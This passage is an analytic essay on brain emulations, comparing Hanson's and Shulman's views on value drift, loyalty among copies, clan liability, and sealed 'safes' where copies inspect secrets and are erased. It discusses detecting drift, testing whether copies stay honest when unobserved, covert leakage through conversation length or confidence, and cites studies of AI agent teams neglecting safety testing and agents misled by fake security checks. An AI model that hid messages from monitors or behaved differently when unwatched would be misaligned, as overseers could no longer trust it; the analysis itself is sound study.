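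The central em couldn't solve this by learning every trade itself. If each trade takes 20,000 hours of training, as assumed earlier, learning 100 trades would take two million hours, or more than 450 years of 12-hour days. Hanson expects ems to become too inflexible to compete long before then.

Hanson also doubts that the group would keep the same values. When parts of a large system adapt to different local conditions, their values may change in different directions, and finding and correcting the differences might take a lot of work. On this view, the tax specialist and the weapons specialist could come to disagree about what the government is for just by becoming good at their jobs.

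The retraining and retesting in *AGI and Lock-in* partly answer both objections. A ruler doesn't need one template for all work. The accounting specialist and the weapons specialist can each be a tested version of the same original with small changes, and nobody has to merge them. At 165,000 dollars a round, testing 100 specialists once a month would cost 16.5 million dollars a month, which a government could afford.

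But such a system would still miss some discoveries. Sotala and Valpola give the example of a link between economics and physics that only someone who knows both subjects deeply would notice. An economist and a physicist could find it by talking, but only if they first guessed that the conversation would be worthwhile. Training that changes a mind as little as possible also leaves out the odd experiences that often lead to new ideas.

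Whether this matters depends on the ruler's rivals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman ask whether a dominant institution could keep its goals stable, and such an institution can survive being inefficient if it can stop anyone else from using better methods. Hanson has competing organisations in mind, where a group that innovated slowly would lose business to one that tolerated more drift. His objection is therefore strong against a company run from one mind, but much weaker against a world government.

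### Two kinds of ageing

A worker who keeps learning will eventually age mentally, which resets prevent. Hanson argues that brains, like other complex systems that adapt to particular surroundings, become inflexible with experience. He expects ems to become uncompetitive within a few subjective centuries, and on The Jim Rutt Show he put the limit at roughly one century.

Hanson often compares this to the decay of software. According to Scalable Path's *Why Software Eventually Rots and How to Beat the Clock*, a summary of an interview with him, each new feature adds parts that depend on one another, until fixing the software again costs more than starting over. Programmers can delay this by replacing old parts one at a time, but he thinks they can't prevent it.

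The computer scientist Daniel Lemire disagrees. In *Would an artificial intelligence "grow old"?* (2015), he argues that old software typically fails because people stop updating it while the systems around it change. His main counterexample, which Hanson quotes in *Why Does Software Rot?*, is Linux. Linus Torvalds wrote the core of the operating system for one kind of personal computer. After decades of heavy revision, it runs much of the internet and forms the basis of Android phones.

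Linux is good evidence that a complex system need not become rigid as it grows. But programmers can read its code and reorganise it, which nobody can do with an em, so it is weaker evidence about brains. Human lives don't settle the matter either, because nobody has lived for two centuries and old people's brains have physical damage that an emulation might not reproduce. Some limit seems likely, but Hanson's figures are guesses.

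Resetting an em to its best age avoids this stiffness, but a template that never changes goes out of date, as Lemire describes. The short story "Lena" (2021) by qntm, the pen name of the British writer Sam Hughes, portrays this ageing through a fictional encyclopedia article about MMAcevedo, a 2031 scan of a neurology graduate's brain. Decades later, industry considers the scan obsolete, but people still run millions of copies because it is free and Acevedo is agreeable.

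In the story, operators get the best work from Acevedo by telling him the year is 2033. If they give an earlier date, he wonders why his simulated surroundings are so good, and if they give a much later one, he asks what has happened to the world. When a job requires him to know the true year, they tell him a short, largely made-up history.

Every copy of Acevedo starts exactly as he was in 2031, so his values haven't drifted. But each year his employers have to explain more to him or deceive him more. The same would happen much sooner in Hanson's economy. If output doubles every month, a year-old template is twelve doublings behind. At our rate of about fifteen years per doubling, that is a gap of 180 years, like employing someone from the 1840s today.

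An old template can also become a worse guide to its own goals. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that most goals depend on other concepts, whose meanings can change. A guard might have sworn loyalty to a republic that has since united with its neighbour. The template doesn't settle whether he now owes loyalty to the new state, to the old one's former leaders, or to nobody.

### Drift or a better judgment

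Somebody has to tell the guard about the union before he can decide, and he may then want something his template never wanted. The ruler needs to know whether the guard's values have drifted or whether he is applying the old ones to new facts. The same question arises if the inspector asks to stop prosecuting smugglers. She may have come to like them, or she may have learned that they are bringing in medicine during an epidemic, in which case her template would make the same request if it knew.

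*AGI and Lock-in* offers three grounds for suspecting drift:

1. The original stated its values so clearly that any sensible listener would see that the new wishes contradict them. An inspector whose template said she must never take bribes, and who now proposes to take one, has drifted.
2. A short but faithful summary of the new wishes or reasoning would convince a less informed version that the later one had broken a rule it never wanted broken. The institution can look for such summaries, and can have fresh copies question the experienced one.
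3. The judgment depends on something that the copies themselves consider irrelevant. If copies that hear the prosecution first vote to convict, and copies that hear the defence first vote to acquit, the order of the speeches has influenced the verdict.

The summary test is the most useful of these because it works even when nobody wrote the rule down. But a summary can be accurate and still mislead. A fresh copy who hears only that the inspector wants to stop prosecuting smugglers may well be alarmed, while one who also hears about the medicine may not. Whoever writes the summaries can therefore strongly influence the result. Varying the order of the arguments can't detect an argument that persuades everybody no matter when they hear it.

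The summary test also makes the original's judgment final. If a government in 1850 had stored a typical official as its template, he might have heard a fair summary of the case for letting women vote and been certain that his successors had betrayed his principles. He would have judged this to be drift, though most people today would call it progress. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that their methods can suppress changes that come from reflection and learning, and they hope many institutions would want to allow such changes.

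If the copies still can't agree, a cautious institution could choose an option that is safe but not the best, and keep the troubling argument away from its workers in future. It could also forbid research into philosophical questions that might unsettle them. At the extreme, it could halt technological and social change, which would keep its templates up to date. But it could do that only if it had enough power to stop everyone else from changing the world too.

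## Whether copies with the same values are loyal

Even if a ruler prevents all value drift, copies with the same values may not serve the ruler, or even get on with each other. Shulman nevertheless expects related copies to work together much as cells in a body or insects in a colony do. Hanson thinks they will trust each other more than relatives do today, but will still need contracts, courts and supervision.

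### Character, goals, affection and service

Two copies of one template start with the same character. They are equally brave, patient and greedy, and would act alike in the same circumstances. They may still want different things, because many of a person's wishes are about herself. If the contract lawyer wants to be rich, each of her copies wants to be rich herself, and gains nothing when another copy succeeds.

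Copies want the same outcome only when the wish doesn't depend on who has it. If a lawyer who wants her country to abolish the death penalty is copied, both copies want it abolished. Either would be pleased if the other brought it about, so they could campaign together for years without liking each other.

Similarity doesn't guarantee affection, which would lead a copy to treat its sibling's welfare as a reason to act. The blog post *How identical twin sisters feel about nieces vs their own daughters* points out that a woman is as closely related to her identical twin's daughter as to her own. The post has only hearsay that such twins usually care more about their own daughters, but this is easy to believe. An em might likewise feel little for a stranger who has her memories.

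A ruler needs guards who are loyal, meaning that they have a lasting disposition to serve the ruler even when they would gain from betrayal. Guards can be loyal in this sense without caring about each other. If they would die for each other but have no loyalty to the ruler, their affection makes a rebellion by any one of them more dangerous. Testers who find that copies agree, cooperate or are fond of each other therefore still have to find out what the copies would do for their employer.

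### Two copies and one computer

Suppose two copies of the lawyer are running and one of their computers fails, so only one copy can continue. Each values her own survival at 100 and the other's at nothing. If they fight over the remaining computer, each has an even chance of winning, and the fight itself leaves each of them worse off by 10, so fighting is worth 40 to each. They are in conflict even though their values are identical, because each values only her own survival.

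Each copy can expect 50 from a coin toss and 40 from a fight, so both should prefer the toss. But whoever loses the toss gets nothing unless she then starts a fight, so either somebody has to enforce the agreement or she has to care enough about the winner to give way.

Suppose each copy cares enough about the other to count her gains and losses at a fraction k of her own. Giving way is then worth 100k to the loser and fighting is worth 40 + 40k, so she gives way only if k is more than two-thirds. If each copy would lose 40 by fighting instead of 10, she gives way when k is more than one-ninth. Mild affection can therefore prevent a fight that would be very destructive, but when fighting would do little damage, copies need to care about each other almost as much as themselves.

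If the copies cared only about abolishing the death penalty, they would have nothing to fight over. Either could carry on the campaign, and they would only need to decide which was better placed to do it.

Copies also reason alike, which might help even selfish ones to cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) describes how nine language models played this game after the researchers told them how similar the other player was. Six of the models always betrayed a player with 0 per cent similarity and always cooperated at 100 per cent, and their reasoning was mostly about their own payoffs.

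Two selfish copies of a lawyer might agree to toss the coin because each can expect the other to decide as she does. After the toss they are in different positions, and the loser can no longer assume that the winner faces the same choice. Their similar reasoning may therefore help them less in keeping the agreement than in reaching it.

### Shulman's case for superorganisms

Shulman defines a superorganism by what its members do. They are related emulations who will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims, and it doesn't matter whether they do so because they love the cause, because they see ending as forgetting, or for some mixture of reasons. His argument that such groups would come to dominate has five steps:

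1. Willingness to end makes workers more productive. Employers can start each job from a rested template, and can delete failed training experiments to free the hardware, as long as the copies don't resist.
2. Copies of a thoroughly tested template all start with the same known motives.
3. If each copy ends after a short time, its motives have no time to diverge.
4. When wages barely cover the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage allows one lineage to outbid the others for computers. Ems who live on their wages and have no such advantage can no longer afford to run.
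5. Self-sacrificing groups therefore come to make up most of the population, unless some form of world government prevents it.

The earlier figures illustrate the effect of competition. A task copy needs about 1.17 run-hours to do an hour's work, so at 5 dollars per run-hour it can sell that hour for about 5.85 dollars. A persisting worker who sells 12 hours a day at that price earns about 70 dollars but pays 120 dollars for a full day of computing, so she soon runs out of money unless she owns something. An em with enough hardware or shares could live on the income from them without sacrificing anything, so Shulman's argument applies to wage earners but not necessarily to the owners of the economy.

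Shulman thinks superorganisms would also do well where the law is weak. A group that has spent heavily on improving a template can recover its money only if the number of copies is limited. Ordinary software companies rely on patents and copyright to limit copying, but applying such laws to people would be hard, both ethically and practically. The members of a superorganism would limit their own copying voluntarily, because they all want the group to be able to pay for the next improvement.

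A government could ban disposable workers, but it would have to compete with countries that allowed them. If economies doubled every four weeks where such workers were legal and every five weeks where they weren't, after a year a permissive country's economy would be six times as large as that of a rival that started out equal. Shulman expects some governments to drop their bans to avoid this, and others to come under the influence of the country that got ahead.

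The productivity argument gives good reason to expect workers who don't mind ending, but much less reason to expect workers who serve a common cause. The plumber who regards the end of each copy as two forgotten hours gives his employer the whole saving, yet he may care only about his own comfort. Competition would spread his attitude just as fast as a soldier's devotion to her country. To show that workers would serve a common cause, Shulman has to rely on cases where workers need more than calm about ending, such as holding back from copying, or war.

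### A war that kills nine in ten of the winners

Shulman imagines two powers armed with weapons of mass destruction. Either could destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's inhabitants. One power consists of individuals who care mainly about themselves, and for them an attack would be a disaster because each would have a 90 per cent chance of dying. The other is a superorganism, which could quickly replace its lost members by building new hardware with the spoils of war. Its members would regard the loss as no worse than the deletions of an ordinary working day, so the threat of retaliation might not deter them.

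The attack would set the superorganism back further than this suggests. Templates stored out of range survive a war, but the computers that run them don't. Suppose the superorganism doubles in size every month and the war reduces it to a tenth. It regains its old size in a little over three months, but without the war it would by then have been ten times larger. If growth continues at the same rate, it remains at a tenth of the size it could have been. Attacking makes sense only if the spoils speed up its growth a great deal, if growth will soon reach a limit such as a shortage of land, or if the rival is likely to strike first. Hanson similarly says in his book that ems need not fear death but would still fear the destruction that war brings.

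Backups also make the two powers less different. Self-concerned ems who regard a stored copy as survival wouldn't face a 90 per cent chance of death if their backups were safe. They might be nearly as willing as the superorganism to risk a war, even if they shared no aims. Shulman is still right that the usual threat to kill most of an enemy's population could fail against either kind of em. A rival would have to threaten the hardware, the stored templates or whatever else the attackers cared about.

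### Hanson's reply

In his 2011 reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson accepts that creatures who share values can coordinate better, but he doubts that the improvement is large or easy to achieve. Evolution and human history have produced plenty of shared values on a small scale and much less on a large one. Values are more alike among the parts of one brain than among the members of a family or species, and more alike within a team or firm than within a nation.

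Hanson suspects that Shulman pictures a mind's values as a small file, and that installing the same file everywhere is as easy as installing a different one in each place. Em clans can do something close to this at first, because copying a mind also copies its values. Nations have never been able to copy their citizens, so their history is weak evidence about copies that have just started work. It is better evidence about copies that have specialised. Hanson also objects that a single template would limit innovation, which suggests that many copies would have to specialise.

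Hanson also doubts that trainers could make minds much more devoted without weakening something else. Genetic and cultural evolution have long shaped people to fit into strongly loyal teams, so pushing loyalty further would probably reduce another trait, such as mental agility. This is plausible, but evolution also limited loyalty because people who readily die for unrelated colleagues tend to have fewer children. An employer can make as many copies of a devoted template as it wants, so trainers may be able to increase loyalty further than evolution did before minds lose much agility.

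Hanson points out that copies with perfectly matched values can still coordinate poorly. Two copies who both want a fire put out may each assume that the other has called the fire brigade. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues had teams of one manager and eight programmers build software to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. All the members of a team ran on the same AI model and shared the same goals. With the most capable model, the share of cases detected by the teams' software was 59 percentage points lower than when one copy worked alone. Team members tested the whole system less often and tended to leave problems outside their own part of the job to others. The most reliable remedy was to put one member in charge of safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements.

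Hanson thinks most of the gains Shulman describes are available through property, contracts and trade. Farmers have long gone hungry when their land produced too little, and lost out to neighbours who used land better, without anyone needing to share values. Ems can also agree in advance that a copy will end when it can't pay for more running time. Workers must accept this peacefully, which Hanson expects to take much less selection than devotion to a group would.

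The same kind of contract could forbid copies of an improved template from multiplying. A superorganism would need property rights anyway, to stop members of other clans from robbing or enslaving its own. Hanson argues that once a society has courts for that purpose, applying their rules within a clan costs little extra.

Hanson expects some growth in the groups that share values. All the workers in one kind of job would probably be copies of the same highly trained em, so they would find it easier to agree and could coordinate a bit better. But he sees no reason this would lead to a single group covering a whole civilisation. Even if sharing values became more worthwhile than it is today, the groups that do it might become only somewhat larger.

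In his own book, however, Hanson allows for very large groups. If 1,000 clans earn most of the wages in a world of 100 billion working ems, an average clan could have nearly 100 million members, more than most countries have now. Hanson expects ems to trust their clans more than people trust their families or identical twins. He also expects clans to raise money, accept liability, negotiate wages, buy goods and take part in politics as single units. This is more than the slight improvement in coordination that he conceded to Shulman, though far short of a group whose members live to serve it.

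To settle the dispute, Shulman would have to show that devotion adds something that calm workers and good contracts can't provide, and that it keeps adding more as groups grow. A fair test would give two organisations the same template and hardware, but have one rely on contracts and the other on shared aims. Devotion would be most likely to outperform contracts where no court can enforce them, for example in a secret theft or a war between states.

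Hanson would have to show that contracts still work when one party will be gone within the hour, and that someone reliable enforces them. Shulman suggests that rules about ems might be hard to enforce without em police, who might have to be superorganisms to keep their values stable. If he is right, Hanson's market of independent traders would depend on at least one devoted group to protect it. Hanson's reply is probably convincing for ordinary business, but Shulman's case is probably stronger for soldiers and police.

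### When a worker has an hour left

People usually keep contracts partly because they expect to be there when someone enforces them. A worker whose career lasts a subjective century works more than 400,000 hours, and after nearly all of them her employer can still reward or punish her. A task copy that runs for just over an hour can't be fined the next week and has no use for a good reference.

The approaching end also makes the copy harder to bribe, because it has no time to spend the money. A briber would have to offer it more time. At 5 dollars per run-hour, 1,000 dollars would pay for another 200 hours, which would strongly tempt a copy that wanted to live and expected to run for only one more. A copy that sees its end as forgetting would be much less tempted. Employers who choose templates for their calm about ending also get some protection against bribery, but not against a copy that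 would betray them out of anger or conviction.

Concern for the clan could deter a short-lived copy in place of concern for its own future. Suppose a copy can steal 1,000 dollars from a client, with an even chance that the theft is discovered after the copy has ended and a court fines the clan. If the copy would be stealing for the clan, any fine above 2,000 dollars should deter it, even if it cares only slightly about its siblings, because the clan would lose more on average than it gained. But suppose the copy wants the money to buy running time for itself, and cares about each dollar the clan loses only a hundredth as much as a dollar of its own. The fine would then have to exceed 200,000 dollars to deter it.

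Clan liability relies only partly on the copy's feelings, because the siblings who would have to pay can also act beforehand. They can choose a more honest template, limit what each copy can access, or refuse jobs that offer too much temptation. Clans know their own members very well, so they may do this better than an employer could.

A clan can lose more from a damaged reputation than from a fine. If clients pay an extra 10 cents an hour for a clan they trust, and the clan sells a billion hours a year, its reputation is worth 100 million dollars a year. One theft could put all of that at risk. When a copy steals, clients have good reason to think that others from the same template would have done so in its place, so the clan can't claim the thief was an exception as easily as a family can with a dishonest cousin. This gives the clan a strong reason to hide the theft, so clients would need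 some way to find out about it that doesn't depend on the clan.

Collective punishment is open to the objection that it punishes people for a crime they didn't commit. *What If Everyone Was A Clone?*, a set of notes on an imaginary society of biological clones, suggests that such a society would probably need it anyway, because neither witnesses nor cheap DNA tests could tell one clone from another. Ems could often tell copies apart, since Hanson expects them to want reliable records of who copied whom and when. But the guilty copy may have ended before investigators identify it, leaving only its clan to hold responsible. Collective punishment is easier to defend if the clan accepted it in advance, much as a company accepts responsibility for what its employees do at work.

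Selecting for loyalty doesn't depend on anything happening after a copy ends. If testers find a template whose copies stay honest in their last few minutes, even when they believe nobody will find out, the employer doesn't need to threaten them. The tests would have to stage many such endings, since a copy that behaves well when it expects a long career may behave differently when it is about to end. A clean record could rule out frequent thefts, but not a rare one that would ruin the employer.

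An employer could also promise the copy retirement and withdraw it on discovering a theft a week later, so the copy would still have something to lose. On the earlier figures, however, even retirement at a thousandth of human speed makes a task copy more expensive than a worker who sleeps, so employers might offer it only in positions of unusual trust. Retirement may also be worth little to the copy. Hanson notes that the instability of em civilisation limits how long a slow retiree can expect to live. At a thousandth of human speed, ten years of clock time would give the retiree less than four days of experience.

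The copy also has to believe the promise of retirement. Once the job is done, the employer can save money by ending the copy anyway, and the copy can't complain afterward. A clan that kept track of its retirees could complain on its behalf and warn other members against the employer. Retirement also appeals most to copies who mind being ended, and these are the most likely to accept a rival's offer to keep them running. An employer who relies on the promise may therefore end up with the workers who most need monitoring.

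A business could combine all of these methods and would probably have little trouble with its task copies. A ruler is in a worse position because several of the methods work only while the ruler is in power. If a guard's clan takes over the palace, nobody is left to fine it, and it can set its members' retirement terms itself. Liability can therefore deter only a coup that will probably fail, and the ruler has to rely on the guards' own character, or on other forces that could defeat them, for protection against one that will probably succeed.

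### Clan members in rival firms

Clan liability works because copies care about their clan, but the same concern can make them disloyal to their employers. Because a few clans do most of the work, rival firms will often employ copies of the same person. Suppose the client who is getting divorced hires a copy of the lawyer, and his wife hires another copy from a different firm. The two copies know each other's habits so well that neither could bluff the other, so they might settle the case in an afternoon.

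The lawyers might also quietly let the work drag on. If each charges 20 dollars an hour and costs 5 to run, every needless hour earns them 30 dollars between them. If competition has brought the fee down to 6 dollars, the same hour earns them only 2, so low wages remove most of the financial reason to cheat. Some reason remains if the lawyers want as many of their clan as possible to have work, because each extra hour keeps two of them running.

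Hiring raises a similar problem. Hanson thinks that clan nepotism would do more damage than family nepotism does now, and that ems would need strong policies against it. One reason is that a manager today has a limited number of relatives to hire, while a clan can produce a qualified sibling for every vacancy. Clan nepotism is also hard to prove, because the sibling may be the best candidate. The firm could have managers from other clans do the hiring, or compare the later performance of workers hired by their siblings with that of everyone else.

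Supervision would also be weaker. Noe (2015) modelled family firms using the biological theory that individuals value a relative's gains according to how closely they are related. In the model, closer kinship makes monitoring less effective and encourages nepotistic hiring. It can still make the firm more efficient overall, because a manager who cares about the owner has a reason to look after the owner's money. But if the managers and workers are related only to each other, the owner gets weaker monitoring without this benefit, as does a ruler who appoints a guard's siblings to inspect the guard.

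Hanson bases his general worry on his reading of history. In his Overcoming Bias post *Beware Extended Family*, he writes that clans organised production, marriage, politics, war, law and insurance in most farming societies. People trusted their own clan and felt little duty to treat outsiders fairly. Industry needed people who would move, change jobs and deal fairly with strangers, so industrial societies grew rich partly by weakening extended families. In another post on the blog, he predicts that em firms and cities will likewise give up some of the cooperation that clans offer, watching for nepotism and avoiding heavy reliance on any one clan so that they can match workers to jobs more flexibly.

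*The Clan and the Corporation* (2015), a study of China and Europe over the last thousand years, gives some support to both Hanson and Shulman. It argues that people who feel morally bound to a group need less outside enforcement, which helps the group act together, roughly as Shulman expects of copies. But the typical group was the clan in China and the corporation in Europe, so people can also become loyal to an organisation that isn't their family. An employer would want ems to be loyal to the firm in this way.

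Hanson expects most ems to feel so secure in their clan identity that they put more effort into identifying with their job, team and colleagues. He also predicts that newly copied teams would quickly develop their own cultures, and that clans would bond better if their members avoided meeting. A firm could therefore put only one member of each clan in a team. An accountant who wanted to divert money to other members of her clan would then need colleagues from other clans to keep quiet about it. But they might do so if they were loyal mainly to the team.

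Firms can also give a clan a financial stake in their success. Hanson expects clans to invest in the firms that employ their members, and thinks these investments, together with clan reputations, would help firms and clans trust each other. Firms could then let employees work on their own premises and in their own distinctive ways, and employees could focus on being useful rather than looking good in evaluations.

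Part ownership of a firm by a clan discourages wasteful nepotism but not plain theft. Suppose a clan owns 40 per cent of a firm, and a manager gives jobs to unsuitable siblings, which costs the firm 1,000 dollars and benefits the clan by 300. The clan loses 400 dollars through its shares, so it ends up 100 dollars worse off and has a reason to stop the manager. But if the manager transfers 1,000 dollars from the firm to the clan, the clan still gains 600 after the loss on its shares, so the firm needs auditors and courts to deter theft.

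It could also create a new problem when the clan works for several competitors. A clan with a 40 per cent stake in each of two rival law firms loses money whenever one cuts its fees to win clients from the other. Hanson expects clans to avoid having their members compete, for the sake of unity. Employees might then serve their firms faithfully while the clients of both firms pay more.

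## Copies that examine secrets and are then ended

A firm that doubts a clan's loyalty needs auditors, but an auditor who has read the firm's books can tell her siblings at a rival firm what she saw. A task copy can read everything without this risk if it ends as soon as it has reported, because it passes on only its finding.

### Auditors, counsellors and police

Hanson expects ems to protect privacy in auditing, counselling and law enforcement by ending copies after they have examined secrets. An auditor's copy might read a company's accounts, report which entries are wrong, and end without telling anyone about the customer list. A counsellor's copy might listen to a client for an hour and then end, so that only the client remembers the conversation.

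Police copies would study private information, report only the violations of law they found, and then be ended. A human officer who searches a home for a stolen painting also sees the owner's letters and medicines, and remembers them. *Bits Of Secrets*, a post on Overcoming Bias, suggests that people might even invite a search by a copy to prove that they have no stolen goods. How much privacy this protects depends on the law, however. Where criticising the government is a crime, a copy would also report letters that criticise it.

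The police would be tempted to carry out many more searches if they were inexpensive and embarrassed nobody, so even rare mistakes would add up. Suppose police copies search a million homes, 1,000 of which contain stolen goods, and reach the right answer 99 per cent of the time. They correctly report 990 homes and wrongly report 9,990, so more than nine in ten of the accused are innocent. The accused can't question the copy that reported them, because it has ended, and a second copy of the same officer would probably repeat the mistake. The police could instead require each report to name an object and its location, such as a painting behind a wardrobe, so that an ordinary officer can check. Such a report reveals more than a bare accusation, but only about the people accused.

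### Hanson's safe

Sometimes the person with the secret is the one who wants to convince others. Hanson gives the example of a president who says that the country must invade Iraq, but that the reasons are state secrets. A citizen who doubts this could check with what he calls a safe, a sealed setting in which copies examine secrets and from which only a tiny answer comes out. It works as follows:

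1. Operators copy the president and the citizen into an isolated computer, perhaps with access to public sources of information.
2. The president's copy explains the secret reasons.
3. The citizen's copy asks questions and decides whether the reasons are good enough.
4. The citizen's copy chooses "yes" or "no", and the computer releases that one word.
5. The computer erases everything else, including both copies.

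The citizen has more reason to trust this answer than the word of a judge who has seen the papers, because it comes from a copy that was made from her an hour ago and started with all her suspicions.

The copy's answer is evidence, but it doesn't settle whether the war is justified. Suppose the citizen first thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that it is, that her copy would say yes nine times in ten if it is, and that the president's copy would still persuade hers two times in ten if it isn't. The probability of a justified war and a yes is then 0.3 × 0.9, or 0.27, and the probability of an unjustified war and a yes is 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.14. A yes should therefore raise her estimate to 0.27 / 0.41, or 66 per cent, and a no should lower it to 5 per cent. If the president's copy could persuade hers six times in ten when the war isn't justified, a yes would raise her estimate only to 39 per cent.

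At the invented price of 5 dollars per run-hour, an hour in the safe costs 10 dollars for the two copies. If most ems belong to about 1,000 clans and trust their own clan, the president could convince most of the country by admitting one member of each clan, for about 10,000 dollars. The Overcoming Bias post proposes saving more money by letting people bet on what each safe would return and running only a small percentage of the safes.

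### How the president could cheat

The president's copy chooses the evidence, so it might show ten intercepted messages about a hidden weapon and leave out fifty which suggest that the weapon doesn't exist. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) identifies a similar problem with software that inspects information before buying it. The software may lack other information that bears on what it is reading, and the paper proposes a "recursive inspection protocol" to deal with this. In the safe, the citizen's copy would need to be able to open any file that bears on the president's evidence, then any file that bears on that file. She may not know what to look for, so she would also need help from someone who knows the archive and disagrees with the president, such as a copy of an analyst who opposed the war.

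The president could also forge evidence. If ems can't tell a good simulation from reality, a film of a weapons factory proves very little, so agencies would have to date and seal their records before any dispute began. The citizen's copy could also question the spy who wrote a report, using an archive copy of the spy saved on the day the report was written.

A good speaker may persuade the citizen's copy without informing it. The president might rehearse on stolen copies of the citizen, as the plotter did with the palace guard, or keep trying. If a weak case persuades her copy two times in ten, ten different speeches to ten fresh copies have an 89 per cent chance of getting at least one yes. The citizen therefore has to control how often her copy enters a safe, and count every refusal. An opponent inside the safe would also help, because the president can't rehearse replies to objections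 nobody has made yet.

Inside the safe, the president's copy could also reveal that the president has already arranged to hurt the citizen if the answer is no. The Overcoming Bias post proposes an independent judge who is hard to hurt and can make the safe return "void" if they suspect a threat. It might be simpler to let only the citizen hear the answer, as in a secret ballot, because the president can't punish a no without knowing about it.

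Whoever runs the computer might alter the citizen's copy, for example by simulating a drug that makes it more trusting. The citizen should therefore supply the saved state herself, and the computer should check the file's digital fingerprint, a number that changes if anyone alters the file. This check doesn't detect changes made after the copy starts running, so she could test for those by sending other copies into sham safes, where somebody argues for a war she knows is unjustified. If those copies keep answering yes, she shouldn't trust the answer from the real safe.

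The computer's owner could cheat most easily by ignoring the copies and printing "yes". To make this harder, the citizen could choose two random words beforehand and decide privately which one means yes. The computer would release only one of those words, so the answer would still be a single bit, but an owner who didn't know the code would forge the intended answer only half the time. However, an owner who could restart the citizen's copy outside the safe might get the code from it, so the citizen needs a computer that even its owner can't open.

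Erasing the copies protects the secret but also destroys the evidence of any cheating. If the war turns out to have been justified by a lie, nobody can prove what the president's copy said. A company director could also exploit this by having a copy read a damaging report and say only "don't sign". The director could later truthfully deny knowing why. An encrypted record that only a court could open would discourage both abuses, but the secret would be at risk for as long as the record existed.

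### Answers that add up

One yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit of information, but k answers can reveal up to k bits. Suppose the citizen is a spy, and the government has hidden a missile site in one of a million squares on a map. Before entering the safe, she decides that her copy will ignore the arguments about the war and answer yes if the site is in the northern half. The copy forgets what it saw, but she remembers the answer and uses her next copy to halve the remaining area. Twenty answers are enough to find the site, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million.

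The government has to limit the total number of answers about each secret as well as the number each person receives, because twenty spies could each ask one question. It should also publish as little as possible. If 1,000 clan representatives enter safes and the government publishes every vote, the votes could reveal up to 1,000 bits. Publishing only the number of yes votes would reveal at most just under 10 bits, and publishing only the majority verdict would reveal at most one.

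The computer could also reverse one answer in ten at random. Each answer would then carry at most 0.53 bits, so the spy would need about 38 answers instead of 20. But honest citizens would also get the wrong answer one time in ten.

Secrets can leak in other ways too. The president's offer to use a safe reveals that there is a secret worth some expense. The Overcoming Bias post warns that a copy could encode information in the length of the conversation or in its stated confidence. Outsiders might also work out which files the copies read, because a computer often opens recently used files faster. The safe should therefore run for a standard time, give the copies hidden access to a standard range of sources, and return a single bit. If the judge can also answer "void", the three possible answers can carry up to 1.6 bits.

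Even a one-bit answer can reveal too much. Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) point out in *NDAI Agreements* that during the Second World War, the mere news that the Manhattan Project had achieved a controlled nuclear chain reaction would have helped rival programmes avoid dead ends. The president might have a similar problem if the case for war depends on one well-placed spy, because a yes from a famous pacifist could prompt the enemy to start looking for the spy. Before offering a safe, a government has to decide whether it could accept its enemies hearing either answer.

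### Buying information without keeping it

The economist Kenneth Arrow described a similar problem in trade: a buyer can't judge the value of information without seeing it, but once she has seen it, she no longer needs to pay. She could avoid this problem if she could send a copy of herself into a safe to read the information, answer "buy" or "don't buy", and then end. Researchers have tried this with AI agents, which can be made to forget much more easily than people can.

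In *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets*, Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2024) built a simulated marketplace called the Information Bazaar. Each buyer is a language model with a question and a budget. Sellers, also language models, offer it priced passages from 725 research papers. The buyer reads the passages in full and chooses which to buy. The marketplace then erases the rest from the buyer's memory, and the buyer answers the question using only what it bought.

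When the buyers could read the passages instead of just their titles, GPT-4 and Llama 2 bought only the best passage about 17 and 18 per cent more often, respectively, and GPT-3.5 only about 5 per cent more often. In a test with Llama 2, buyers that could inspect passages also wrote better answers for the same money, especially when they spent a lot. But the order of the passages influenced all three models, so whoever arranges them may be able to manipulate even an inspector that reads everything. These are old models, and newer ones may choose better. Because Rahaman and colleagues gave the marketplace control over the buyers' memories, their experiment shows that inspection improves choices but does not show that anybody could make a dishonest buyer forget.

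*NDAI Agreements* proposes having AI agents negotiate inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that is meant to keep even the computer's owner from seeing what runs inside it. An inventor and an investor each send an agent. If both agents accept a deal, the computer releases the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor. If either refuses, the computer deletes the whole session so that neither agent keeps what it learned.

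Stephenson and colleagues analyse this with a mathematical model. Without protection, the investor can take any idea the inventor reveals, so the inventor reveals nothing. If protection is perfect, the inventor reveals everything and the two split the gain from the deal equally. If an invention is worth 400,000 dollars to the inventor alone and a million with the investor's help, the price is 700,000 dollars and each side gains 300,000. The model also allows for agents that make mistakes. A cap on the investor's budget limits overpayment, and the inventor's agent can refuse an offer that is too low.

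The paper also explains why an inspector should see the whole secret. A buyer who asks only whether something can lift 10,000 pounds on very little petrol may expect a forklift and get an elephant. She could ask more questions, but each answer would reveal a little more of the secret, and she might never think to ask whether it needs water. An inspector that saw the elephant would know to ask about that.

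Agents must also recognise when it is safe to talk. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) asked ten language models to play an inventor's agent and scored how much each revealed, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.30 when they told the models the setting was not secure and 0.45 when they said it was. A passed security check raised the average only to 0.47, and three models revealed less after it. A failed check lowered the average to 0.09, and every model revealed less.

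The security checks in the experiment were fake, so the models that talked more freely had been misled about their safety. An em in a safe would have a similar problem, because it could see only what the computer showed it. So the citizen should check the computer with equipment the president doesn't control before her copy enters.

### Inspectors from rival states

Shulman wants to use forgetful inspectors to enforce treaties between states that don't trust each other. Two such states might agree to restrict a dangerous technology, but neither would want the other's inspectors in its laboratories, because they would also learn where its defences are weak. Inspectors from both states would instead work in joint teams inside a program that protects them from tampering and whose code anyone can read. Every member would see the same camera feeds and have a separate way to warn the outside world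 of a violation. Their messages would be public and too short to hide codes in. The computer would regularly return the whole team to a saved state, so that neither side could use what its inspectors learned to plan an attack.

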